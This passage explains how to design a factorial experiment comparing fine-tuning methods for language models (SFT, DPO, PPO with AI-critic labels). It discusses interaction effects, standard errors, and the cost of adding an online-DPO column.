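All 12 models start from the same SFT checkpoint, use the same prompts and get the same tuning budget. The judge should be unrelated to both the answer writers and the critic, and people should judge a sample of the comparisons. The PPO models in the second and fourth rows are RLAIF models, so RLAIF doesn't need a separate column.

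A team that ran only the first SFT model and the last DPO model would find a difference of 17 points and might credit it to DPO. In the full table, DPO adds 2 points with the stronger model's answers and 8 or 9 with the weaker model's. The benefit of DPO depends on which model's answers are used, which statisticians call an interaction. An average effect of about 5 points would describe neither case well, so the tester should report them separately.

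Labels from the AI critic add 1 point on average. That estimate compares six models with six others, so its standard error is about $0.58s$, smaller than that of a comparison of two single runs. Because every model contributes to the estimate for every factor, a factorial design needs fewer repeated runs than separate experiments.

The PPO column still differs from the DPO column in using fresh answers. A fourth column for online DPO would isolate the effect of that difference, but it would require training four more models. If the full design is too expensive, a team can tune each method in one row and reuse the settings in the others, although this could favor the methods whose best settings change least with the data.
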